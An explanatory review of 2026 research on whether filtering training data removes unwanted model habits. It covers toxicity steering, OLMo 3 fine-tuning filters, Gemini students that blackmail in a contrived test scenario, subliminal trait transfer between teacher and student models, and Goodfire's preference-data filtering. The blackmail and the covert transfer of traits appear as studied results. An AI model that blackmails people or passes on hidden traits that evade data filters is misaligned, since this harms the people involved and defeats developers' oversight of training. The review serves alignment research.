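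| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

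Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it, as expected. With each treatment, it was the less toxic of the two. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. Toxicity rose at higher shares but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan.

Li and colleagues think that toxic text helps a model form a clearer internal idea of toxicity. A model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions to put them in, so the directions for different features overlap. They measure a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

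$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for medical vocabulary, suppressing toxicity also disturbs medical writing. In an artificial model with four dimensions and twelve features, a feature that was rare in the training data had more overlap than the others, and adding examples of it reduced that overlap.

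The researchers trained probes to recognise toxic text from the language models' activations, but did not measure entanglement in the models themselves. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in a model trained with 25% 4chan data, and the best probes improved more. This is fairly weak evidence for the entanglement explanation.

Another of their results fits this explanation poorly. If toxicity overlapped less with everything else in the model trained with 4chan, steering that model should do less collateral damage. But strong steering raised its loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, while the loss of the model trained without 4chan rose only from 2.60 to 2.88. The same setting may push the 4chan model further. Comparing the models at similar loss is fairer, and the 4chan model then has a real advantage, but a smaller one than the table suggests. Under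 medium steering its loss was 2.85, close to the other model's 2.88 under strong steering, and its toxicity was much lower on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly higher on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

Li and colleagues tested only small models and took their toxic text from a single forum, which is too little evidence for the definitive answer they claim to give on whether developers should filter toxic text. C4 also contains some toxic pages (about 2%, by Mendu and colleagues' estimate), so the experiments compare training on some toxic text with training on much more. The benefit also depends on someone applying the steering. Anyone who downloads the model trained on 4chan data can leave the steering off, and it will then be more toxic than the model trained without that data.

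### Do the results conflict?

The studies agree on base models. Tice and colleagues found fewer misaligned choices after removing text about AI, and Li and colleagues found that models not trained on 4chan data produced text that was less toxic. Filtering pretraining data can therefore change propensities, so the strong version of the hypothesis, that filtering affects only knowledge, is wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also states that data curation affects both knowledge and propensities, though it relies on several of the same studies.

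The results differ after post-training. The filtered model kept a small advantage in *Alignment Pretraining*, while the model trained on less toxic text ended up worse in the other experiment. A likely reason is that the post-training had different aims. The treatments for toxicity targeted it directly, so they could use a model's clear idea of what it was. The safety examples in *Alignment Pretraining* were mostly about refusing harmful requests, but the test questions were about deception and power, so post-training had less chance to use what the unfiltered model had learned about those subjects.

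A model can sometimes learn to avoid something without understanding it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models trained on data with most medical text removed still learned to refuse health questions, probably because the words were unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity would help less with insults, which can consist entirely of familiar words.

Researchers have also used different standards of success, often judging a knowledge filter by how much training it takes to restore the knowledge and a behaviour filter by how the model acts after ordinary post-training. The protein filter failed by the first standard because $80 of training restored the knowledge, while the filter for text about AI modestly succeeded by the second. The hypothesis is about how knowledge and propensities differ under the same test, and none of these experiments made that comparison.

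Some evidence from later training is consistent with what O'Brien and colleagues expect. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes planting unwanted traits in preference data and then removing them in several ways. Token filtering was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits. But such traits are also harder to label, so the filter may simply have missed more examples of them.

### An experiment that would tell

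A better experiment would plant invented targets in a single corpus and vary precision and frequency separately:

| | In few documents | In many documents |
|---|---|---|
| Precise knowledge | The works of an invented composer | The course of an invented river |
| Propensity | Scorn for beginners at chess | Scorn for beginners at cooking |

Since the researchers would know which documents contained each target, they could set the filter's recall to 0%, 90%, 99% or 100% without any labelling errors. They would remove the same number of documents at random from a fifth corpus. Every model would get the same post-training, including some aimed at scorn, and the researchers would test each model before and after that training. They would also count how many examples it took to bring each target back.

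If precision is what matters, models filtered at 100% recall should know nothing about the composer or the river until somebody supplies the facts, but both kinds of scorn should return after a few examples. If frequency is what matters, filtering at 90% or 99% recall should remove both knowledge of the composer and scorn for chess beginners, while the models should still learn about the river and pick up scorn for cooks from the documents that the filter missed. If Li and colleagues are right, the models trained on the most scorn should be the easiest to train out of it.

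The experiment need not take much compute. Each of the Olmo-1B models took less than 200 GPU-hours to train, so three runs on each of the five corpora would take under 3,000, about a seventh of what Tice and colleagues used to train a single model. But a model that small might never learn the rare targets. Filtering them out would then make no difference, and the researchers would have to plant more copies or train a larger model.

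## Testing whether filtered fine-tuning data removes the behaviour

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can remove examples of a real habit from the data, retrain the model and see whether the habit goes away. Several teams tried this in 2026. Their filters often made little difference, even when they removed many times more examples than seemed to contain the habit. Filtering worked better on deliberately planted behaviour, refusals and some changes from preference training.

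### Why the test needs random removal

To test a filter, a developer trains one model on all the data and another on what the filter leaves, then gives both the same prompts. But the second model has had less training, so it may be a slightly worse assistant and show less of everything that assistants do. The developer therefore needs a random-removal baseline, a third model trained after deleting the same number of items at random. The effect of the filter is the difference between the filtered model and this baseline.

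A small experiment by Rosser and Lee shows why filtering needs to be compared with random removal. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and 18.72% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. When they removed 6,000 examples selected by a gradient-based method, the rate fell by about a third, to 12.15%. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered it to 13.94%. The method's selection therefore accounts for less than two percentage points of the drop, which could easily be chance with 800 answers per model.

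The developer should also remove as much text from the baseline's training data as from the filtered model's. If the flagged documents are unusually long, deleting the same number of documents at random removes fewer tokens, so the developer should match the number of tokens removed instead.

One baseline model may not be enough, because two training runs on the same data can give different results. If the results vary with a standard deviation of $s$, and the developer trains $n$ filtered models and $n$ baselines, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

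$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If $s$ is 4 percentage points, chance could produce a difference of up to about 11 points with one model of each kind, or about 4 points with eight of each.

Even a filter that clearly beats random removal may do so by making the model worse overall. In Rosser and Lee's main experiment, one filter seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but that run had trained the model poorly as an assistant. The model's scores on every other behaviour were also similar to those from before fine-tuning.

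### A control with known answers

The financial-advice mixture was a control. Rosser and Lee knew which examples were bad, so they could check whether their methods were able to find them. Each method ranked all 12,000 examples, and they removed the top 6,000:

| Method | Bad examples removed | Good examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
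| Gradient-based (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

The model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, found 97.3% of the bad examples. Its precision was also 97.3%, because it removed exactly as many examples as there were bad ones. The model trained on the rest gave no misaligned answers, although 163 bad examples remained among the 6,000. Paulo and colleagues had produced plenty of misalignment with only 295 bad examples, but with no good ones to dilute them. (Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that prompts resembling the financial advice might still bring some misalignment out.)

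The gradient-based method removed more bad examples than the activation method but left about twice as much misalignment, perhaps because it missed the most influential ones.

The bad half of this dataset came from a single source, which makes it much easier to filter out than a habit scattered through ordinary fine-tuning data. Still, the control rules out the simplest explanation for the results that followed, that the methods didn't work at all.

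### Seven habits in OLMo 3

For their main experiment, Rosser and Lee used OLMo 3, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2. They took the 7-billion-parameter model after midtraining and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of Ai2's SFT data. They then chose seven behaviours that had become more common. For each one, they wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

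The same kinds of method as in the control ranked all the examples by how much they seemed to contribute to each behaviour. Rosser and Lee removed the top 10%, or in a second round the top 25%, and retrained from the same starting point. They also ran two checks, training a model on coding problems alone and testing whether the midtrained model already had the habit when it stayed on task:

| Behaviour | Did filtering beat random removal? | After training only on coding | Left to explain once the midtrained model stays on task |
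|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and other formatting | Hardly | Present but weaker | A fair amount |
| Presenting both sides | Hardly | Present | Little or nothing |
| Citing ethical theories | Hardly | Present | Little or nothing |
| Leaning liberal | Hardly | Present | Little or nothing |
| Favouring China's government | Hardly | Present | Little or nothing |
| Calling feelings valid | Hardly | Present but weaker | A fair amount |
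| Refusing and redirecting | Yes | No increase | A fair amount |

Only about 0.2% of the examples, or 50 documents, contained "valid" near a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Most surprisingly, after Rosser and Lee removed 2,500 documents, the model still told users that their feelings were valid just as often.

Poor precision can't explain this. If the judge had been as accurate here as in the control, it would have flagged about 49 of the 50 documents along with 680 others, well within the 2,500. Filtering would then have removed almost all the explicit validation, even though most of the removed text would have been harmless. Rosser and Lee don't report how many of the 50 documents each method removed, so we don't know whether the judge was that accurate. In their published prompt, they told the judge to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect influences, such as deference to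 the user, so it may have ranked some deferential answers about software above explicit reassurance.

For the habit of presenting both sides, they also removed more and more documents in order of the judge's scores. The habit declined, but no faster than when they removed documents at random.

Rosser and Lee removed the asterisks that mark bold text from the training data and kept the words, but the share of answers containing bold text did not fall. Bold text should have been the easiest target for filtering, because a program can find every pair of asterisks.

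Refusal was the exception, because targeted removal reduced it. The model trained only on coding problems did not refuse more than before. When Rosser and Lee added the quarter of the data that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal to the coding problems, refusals came back. This test also needs a random baseline, since any quarter of the data would probably contain some refusals. But together, these results are good evidence that a limited set of examples taught the model to refuse.

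### Habits that were already there

A model trained only on coding problems still picked up some of the validation habit, though its training data included few users in distress. Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. Every example might teach a little of the habit, but too little for any method to detect. Or the model might have learned in midtraining how chatbots talk, so that training it as an assistant on any subject brings out the whole style.

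They favour the second explanation for OLMo 3, whose midtraining included 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. Some of those tokens came from Tulu 3, an earlier instruction dataset that Ai2 also reused in the SFT data. Filtering only the SFT data would not remove what the model had already learned in midtraining.

The midtrained model was hard to test directly because it often drifted off topic, and only 14.5% of its answers were usable as assistant responses. When Rosser and Lee made it begin its reasoning with "Okay", or counted only its usable answers, it behaved more like the fine-tuned model in every respect. For some habits the difference disappeared, so fine-tuning had mainly made the model answer more consistently.

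They also repeated the filtering of two habits on a version of OLMo 3 that had not been through midtraining. This version needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant. Filtering worked somewhat better on it, particularly for validation when they removed 10% of the data. Training on a narrow subject also reproduced the habits less fully. We would expect both results if midtraining had taught part of the style. However, the models that showed less of a habit were often also worse assistants, so some of the improvement may not be real.

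Validation doesn't fit either explanation well. In another test, Rosser and Lee cut off answers from Ai2's finished model just before a habit appeared and had the midtrained model continue them. The results suggested that SFT had taught both refusal and validation, and nobody has yet explained why filtering could remove only one of them.

### Limits and objections

The model in this study was a rough copy of a finished assistant. Rosser and Lee trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and left the original weights unchanged. 49% of the model's answers were usable, compared with 98% for the version Ai2 released. A habit that has little effect in 25,000 examples could have a different effect in the full dataset, which is about a hundred times larger.

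The tests could have missed a modest effect. If half of 100 answers show a habit, the difference between two models has to be about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, though it can be somewhat smaller when both models answer the same questions. The results therefore rule out that filtering nearly eliminated these habits, but it could have reduced one by a tenth without the tests detecting it.

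The result for bold text is the most disputed. One reader attempted a quick replication with help from Claude and found that removing bold from the right data did reduce it in the model's answers. The reader believed that the original experiment had removed bold only from the coding data, although the write-up describes removing it from all the training data. The reader also found bold text in 69% of the midtrained model's answers, compared with 29% in the original study, possibly because the questions were different. If 69% is closer to the truth, fine-tuning added much less bold than it seemed to, so a filter had less to prevent. The replication was informal and may contain errors of its own.

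Another reader objected that midtraining and fine-tuning are no longer clearly distinct, so experiments that start from a midtrained model begin after much of the relevant training. Rosser and Lee agreed, and said this was why they repeated some of the experiments on the earlier version.

### Dropping prompts and replacing answers in Gemini

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team published a study of the same problem, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* The team cared about SFT data because Google DeepMind had found, in the previous post in the series, that Gemini models that had been through only pretraining and SFT behaved very similarly to finished ones on safety tests. If that holds, SFT is the stage where most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour can be changed, although the team does not make this claim about other companies' models.

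The new study looked at three traits:

- Date confusion is when the model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test has 800 requests to summarise documents dated that year.
- Blackmail is measured in a contrived scenario that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone.
- Negative emotion is how upset the model sounds after a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

The team took 10,000 random prompts from OLMo's SFT data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the source of the answers. The fine-tuned model showed date confusion and blackmail when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from OLMo's original data or from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The difference must therefore have come from the answers.

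Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Google's own prompts to OLMo's. With those prompts, the choice of teacher model made little difference.

Next, the team tried to find out which answers were responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two sets of answers, Gemini's or OLMo's, mentioned a date. The team changed what happened to those prompts and to the rest separately:

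| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | Date confusion afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Yes |
| Gemini's | OLMo's | Yes |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Yes, almost unchanged |

The same pattern appeared for blackmail with 540 prompts whose answers involved role-play. Google DeepMind interprets this to mean that Gemini tends to role-play, and that a student model that learns this tendency from it will also play the blackmailer.

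The last row shows the effect of deleting answers, as an ordinary filter would. Even with perfect recall on answers that mention dates, such a filter would have failed, because the remaining Gemini answers were enough to produce the confusion. Replacing the same 734 answers worked, plausibly because the replacements show the model how to respond to dates, whereas after deletion it has to infer this from everything else it has learned about how it should behave.

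This also explains why methods for finding influential examples can fail to find any. Google DeepMind points out that these methods estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data. Suppose any 500 answers from a teacher are enough to pass on a habit. A developer who removes the worst quarter of 25,000 answers still has 18,750, more than 37 times as many as needed. Each answer then has almost no influence by itself, although together they cause the habit.

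Blackmail was harder to control than date confusion. When the team mixed Gemini's and OLMo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, while a smaller share was enough to produce blackmail. Nearly every change to the mixture affected blackmail. In one run, it increased when the team used Gemini's answers for only 89 prompts about potentially harmful requests, less than 1% of the data.

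The comparison with OLMo is harder to interpret for blackmail than for dates. Ai2's own fine-tuned OLMo almost never mentioned in its reasoning that blackmail was possible, so its good score probably reflects a lack of ability. Gemini 3 Flash trained on OLMo's answers mentioned the possibility more often, but was the least likely of the students to blackmail.

### Hidden transfer between models

A filter may fail because the data contains nothing it could recognise. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student became more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

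No person or model judge would find an example of the behaviour in that dataset. The base rate is zero, so recall is undefined, yet the fine-tuned model still acquires the behaviour. If this happened routinely in ordinary fine-tuning, filtering model-written data would do almost nothing to keep unwanted behaviours out.

It appears to depend on rather special conditions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied the effect in small open models fine-tuned with adapters, the method that Rosser and Lee used. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves each weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds a product of two much thinner ones:

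$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank, which is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the change. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 64 has about 3% as many parameters to train as the full matrix.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, at many ranks, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The table shows how often the student named a wolf after training, with and without Qwen's standard system prompt (the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation). Before training, it named a wolf 8.9% of the time.

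| Adapter rank | Same system prompt as in training | No system prompt |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The preference transferred strongly only at medium ranks, and almost vanished without the system prompt. The best rank varied by animal, from 8 for cats to 64 for eagles. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and Llama 3.1 didn't show it at all. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is too fragile to be a reliable way of passing on behaviour.

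They could not examine OpenAI's models in the same way, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't reveal how it trains models. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using that service, so it would be too strong to say that hidden transfer never matters in practice.

Hidden transfer probably doesn't explain the OLMo results. Rosser and Lee used adapters of rank 64, where Nief and colleagues found strong transfer for some animals. But hidden transfer usually requires the teacher and the student to start from the same weights, and the answers in OLMo's SFT data came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which are unrelated to OLMo.

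### Which explanations survive

Google DeepMind began with seven possible reasons why filtering SFT data fails. Its experiments count against most of them for date confusion and blackmail, but not equally strongly:

| Explanation | What the Gemini experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild versions of the trait, and the model exaggerates them. | Still possible |
| The fine-tuning data as a whole implies a certain character, and the trait is part of it. | Still possible, with mild support |
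| The data tells the model that it is Gemini, and it recalls from pretraining how Gemini behaves. | Less likely in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| Hidden transfer carries the trait. | Less likely, because the teacher and the student started from different weights |
| The prompts leave the right behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining. | Less likely, because other teachers' answers to the same prompts removed the trait |
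| Certain prompts make the model generalise oddly, whatever the answers. | Less likely, for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, and no SFT data could change it. | Less likely, for the same reason |

Negative emotion, however, depended on the prompts and hardly at all on the teacher, so a gap in Google's prompts or some particularly frustrating prompts could still be the cause.

The two explanations at the top are hard to tell apart. A researcher who commented on the OLMo study described a related experiment in which a preference for Catholicism remained after the removal of every example that seemed likely to cause it. The researcher thought the remaining text still suggested a certain character, in ways too scattered for anyone to interpret. One of the OLMo study's authors replied that they suspected an expert on Catholicism would find a slight bias in every document. If so,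 the examples that caused the preference stayed in the data because the definition of what to remove was too coarse to include them.

Date confusion increased steadily as Gemini's share of the randomly mixed answers rose. That would happen if the model's confidence in its character grew gradually, but also if each Gemini answer contained a trace of the trait, so the random mixtures don't settle the question.

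### Where Goodfire's filters worked

The clearest successes come from preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. In Goodfire's April 2026 study of OLMo 2, for example, removing the pairs that a probe ranked highest cut harmful answers by 63%. The filtering did not lower the model's scores in mathematics, following instructions or answering harmless questions that look dangerous.

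The training pairs pulled in both directions. In some, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, while in others the preferred answer was the refusal. Many of the pairs the probe picked therefore looked mislabelled, so Goodfire also tried swapping the two answers. In a third approach, it used the probe to find which of the 20 models that had written the answers contributed most to the problem:

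| Change to the training pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---:|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove everything written by the four worst source models | 84% |

Swapping worked better than deletion, as replacing answers had in Gemini. Swapping slightly reduced mathematical ability, whereas removing the four models did not. For small numbers of pairs, the model judge and the gradient-based method did better than the probe, so the ranking of methods depends on how many pairs a developer is willing to remove.

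In June, Goodfire moved to Dolci, Ai2's set of about 260,000 preference pairs for OLMo 3. Its paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, finds which features of a model are more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and uses this to predict what the model will learn. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how the model changed across broad groups of features, and 58% for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, also predicts changes in OLMo 3's values from the preference data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

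As a check, Goodfire added mentions of goblins to the training data. It rewrote about 5% of the answers in the SFT data and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones whose preferred answer mentioned goblins for no good reason. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions. Goodfire then tried four remedies during preference training, including hiding the relevant tokens. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of the work, reports that the company could remove the effect.

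Token filtering was less reliable for the broader planted traits. Goodfire's detectors detected traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in whole answers almost perfectly, with $F_1$ scores of 0.96 to 0.97, but deciding which words make an answer cheerful is much harder.

Goodfire also reduced bold text, emojis, tables and dashes. This seems to conflict with the OLMo study because Goodfire had a more modest goal. Preference training had increased this formatting, and Goodfire aimed to bring it back to its level after SFT, while Rosser and Lee tried to prevent the model from picking it up during SFT. A filter can evidently stop one training stage from strengthening a behaviour without removing what earlier stages taught. Goodfire's filters were also less selective than intended, since a filter aimed at one kind of formatting often reduced the others.

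The remaining results in *Anatomy of Post-Training* are mixed. Preference training made several models with 7 to 70 billion parameters more likely to comply with harmful requests. Filtering helped less consistently than reward shaping, which adjusts the training signal according to how strongly an answer shows a trait. Filtering can only prevent the data from increasing compliance, whereas strong enough reward shaping can make the model refuse more than it did before.

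Goodfire also targeted four more specific behaviours, such as inventing web links on sensitive subjects and flattering users who ask pseudo-profound questions about physics. Its best remedy reduced all four on average, but only the partial drop in invented links was statistically reliable.

The oddest of the four behaviours was a tendency towards questionable fan fiction, including stories in which characters break wind in a pond and kill the fish. Goodfire removed matching examples from the preference data, but preference training still strengthened the behaviour. A search of the earlier SFT data then found a much larger group of similar examples, so the filter may have worked well on the preference data.

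In September, Ai2 published its own account of this work. It contains no new experiment, but it explains why Goodfire could trace the behaviours. Ai2 releases the individual preference pairs, the models from intermediate stages and the training recipes, so Goodfire could change one part and compare the result with an official model, which outsiders can't do for GPT or Claude.

Preference data may be easier to filter than SFT data. Both answers in a pair usually sound like an assistant, so most of what they share cancels out and the model learns mainly from the difference, whereas in SFT it learns from everything in the answer. This would help explain why Goodfire's methods did better, but nobody has filtered the same behaviour from both kinds of data under the same conditions. The target behaviour matters too, because Goodfire's largest success was with refusal, which was also the only behaviour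 that Rosser and Lee could filter.

### Missed cases or a diffuse cause?

When a filtered model shows a habit as often as the random-removal baseline, the developer has to find out whether the filter missed important examples or whether no small set of examples was responsible. A better filter would help only in the first case.

A natural first step is a recall audit, which checks the remaining data for examples the filter missed. If the phrase is rare, someone can check every document that might contain it. About 1.2% of Rosser and Lee's examples, or 300 documents, contained the word "feeling". One person could read them all in about five hours and remove every instance of validation by hand. If a model retrained on the rest still told users that their feelings were valid, missed copies of the phrase would no longer be a plausible explanation.

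Retraining gives further evidence:

| Test | If the filter missed cases | If no small set is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Remove more data, in order of score | The habit falls faster than with random removal | Both fall at about the same rate |
| Filter again with a different kind of method | The new filter may beat random removal | It does no better |
| Train only on subjects where the habit has no place, such as coding | The habit does not appear | The habit appears anyway |
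| Add the flagged examples to that narrow dataset, and in another run the same number of random ones | The flagged examples bring back more of the habit | The two runs give similar results |

A single test can mislead. A blocklist that lacks the word "kobold" will give the worst kobold jokes a score of zero, so removing more data in order of score won't remove them, and the cause will look diffuse when it isn't. Training on a narrow subject has the opposite problem if someone has overlooked cases there, such as goblins in code comments.

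These tests also can't show whether the habit came from an earlier stage of training. To find out, the developer can repeat the fine-tuning from an earlier version of the model, as Rosser and Lee did, or fine-tune the same version on answers from a very different teacher. If the habit persists with the new teacher, it probably comes from pretraining, midtraining or the prompts. If it disappears, the original teacher's answers were at least partly responsible, even if no filter could identify which ones.

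The remedy depends on the result. If the filter missed cases, the developer needs a better filter. If the behaviour came from earlier training data, the developer needs to filter that data, as with the fan fiction. If the teacher's answers cause the behaviour but the cause is spread across many of them, the Gemini experiments suggest replacing the answers to the relevant prompts instead of deleting them. For example, to stop a model from reflexively validating feelings, a developer could take a few hundred conversations with upset users and have another teacher write kind replies that leave out the stock phrase.
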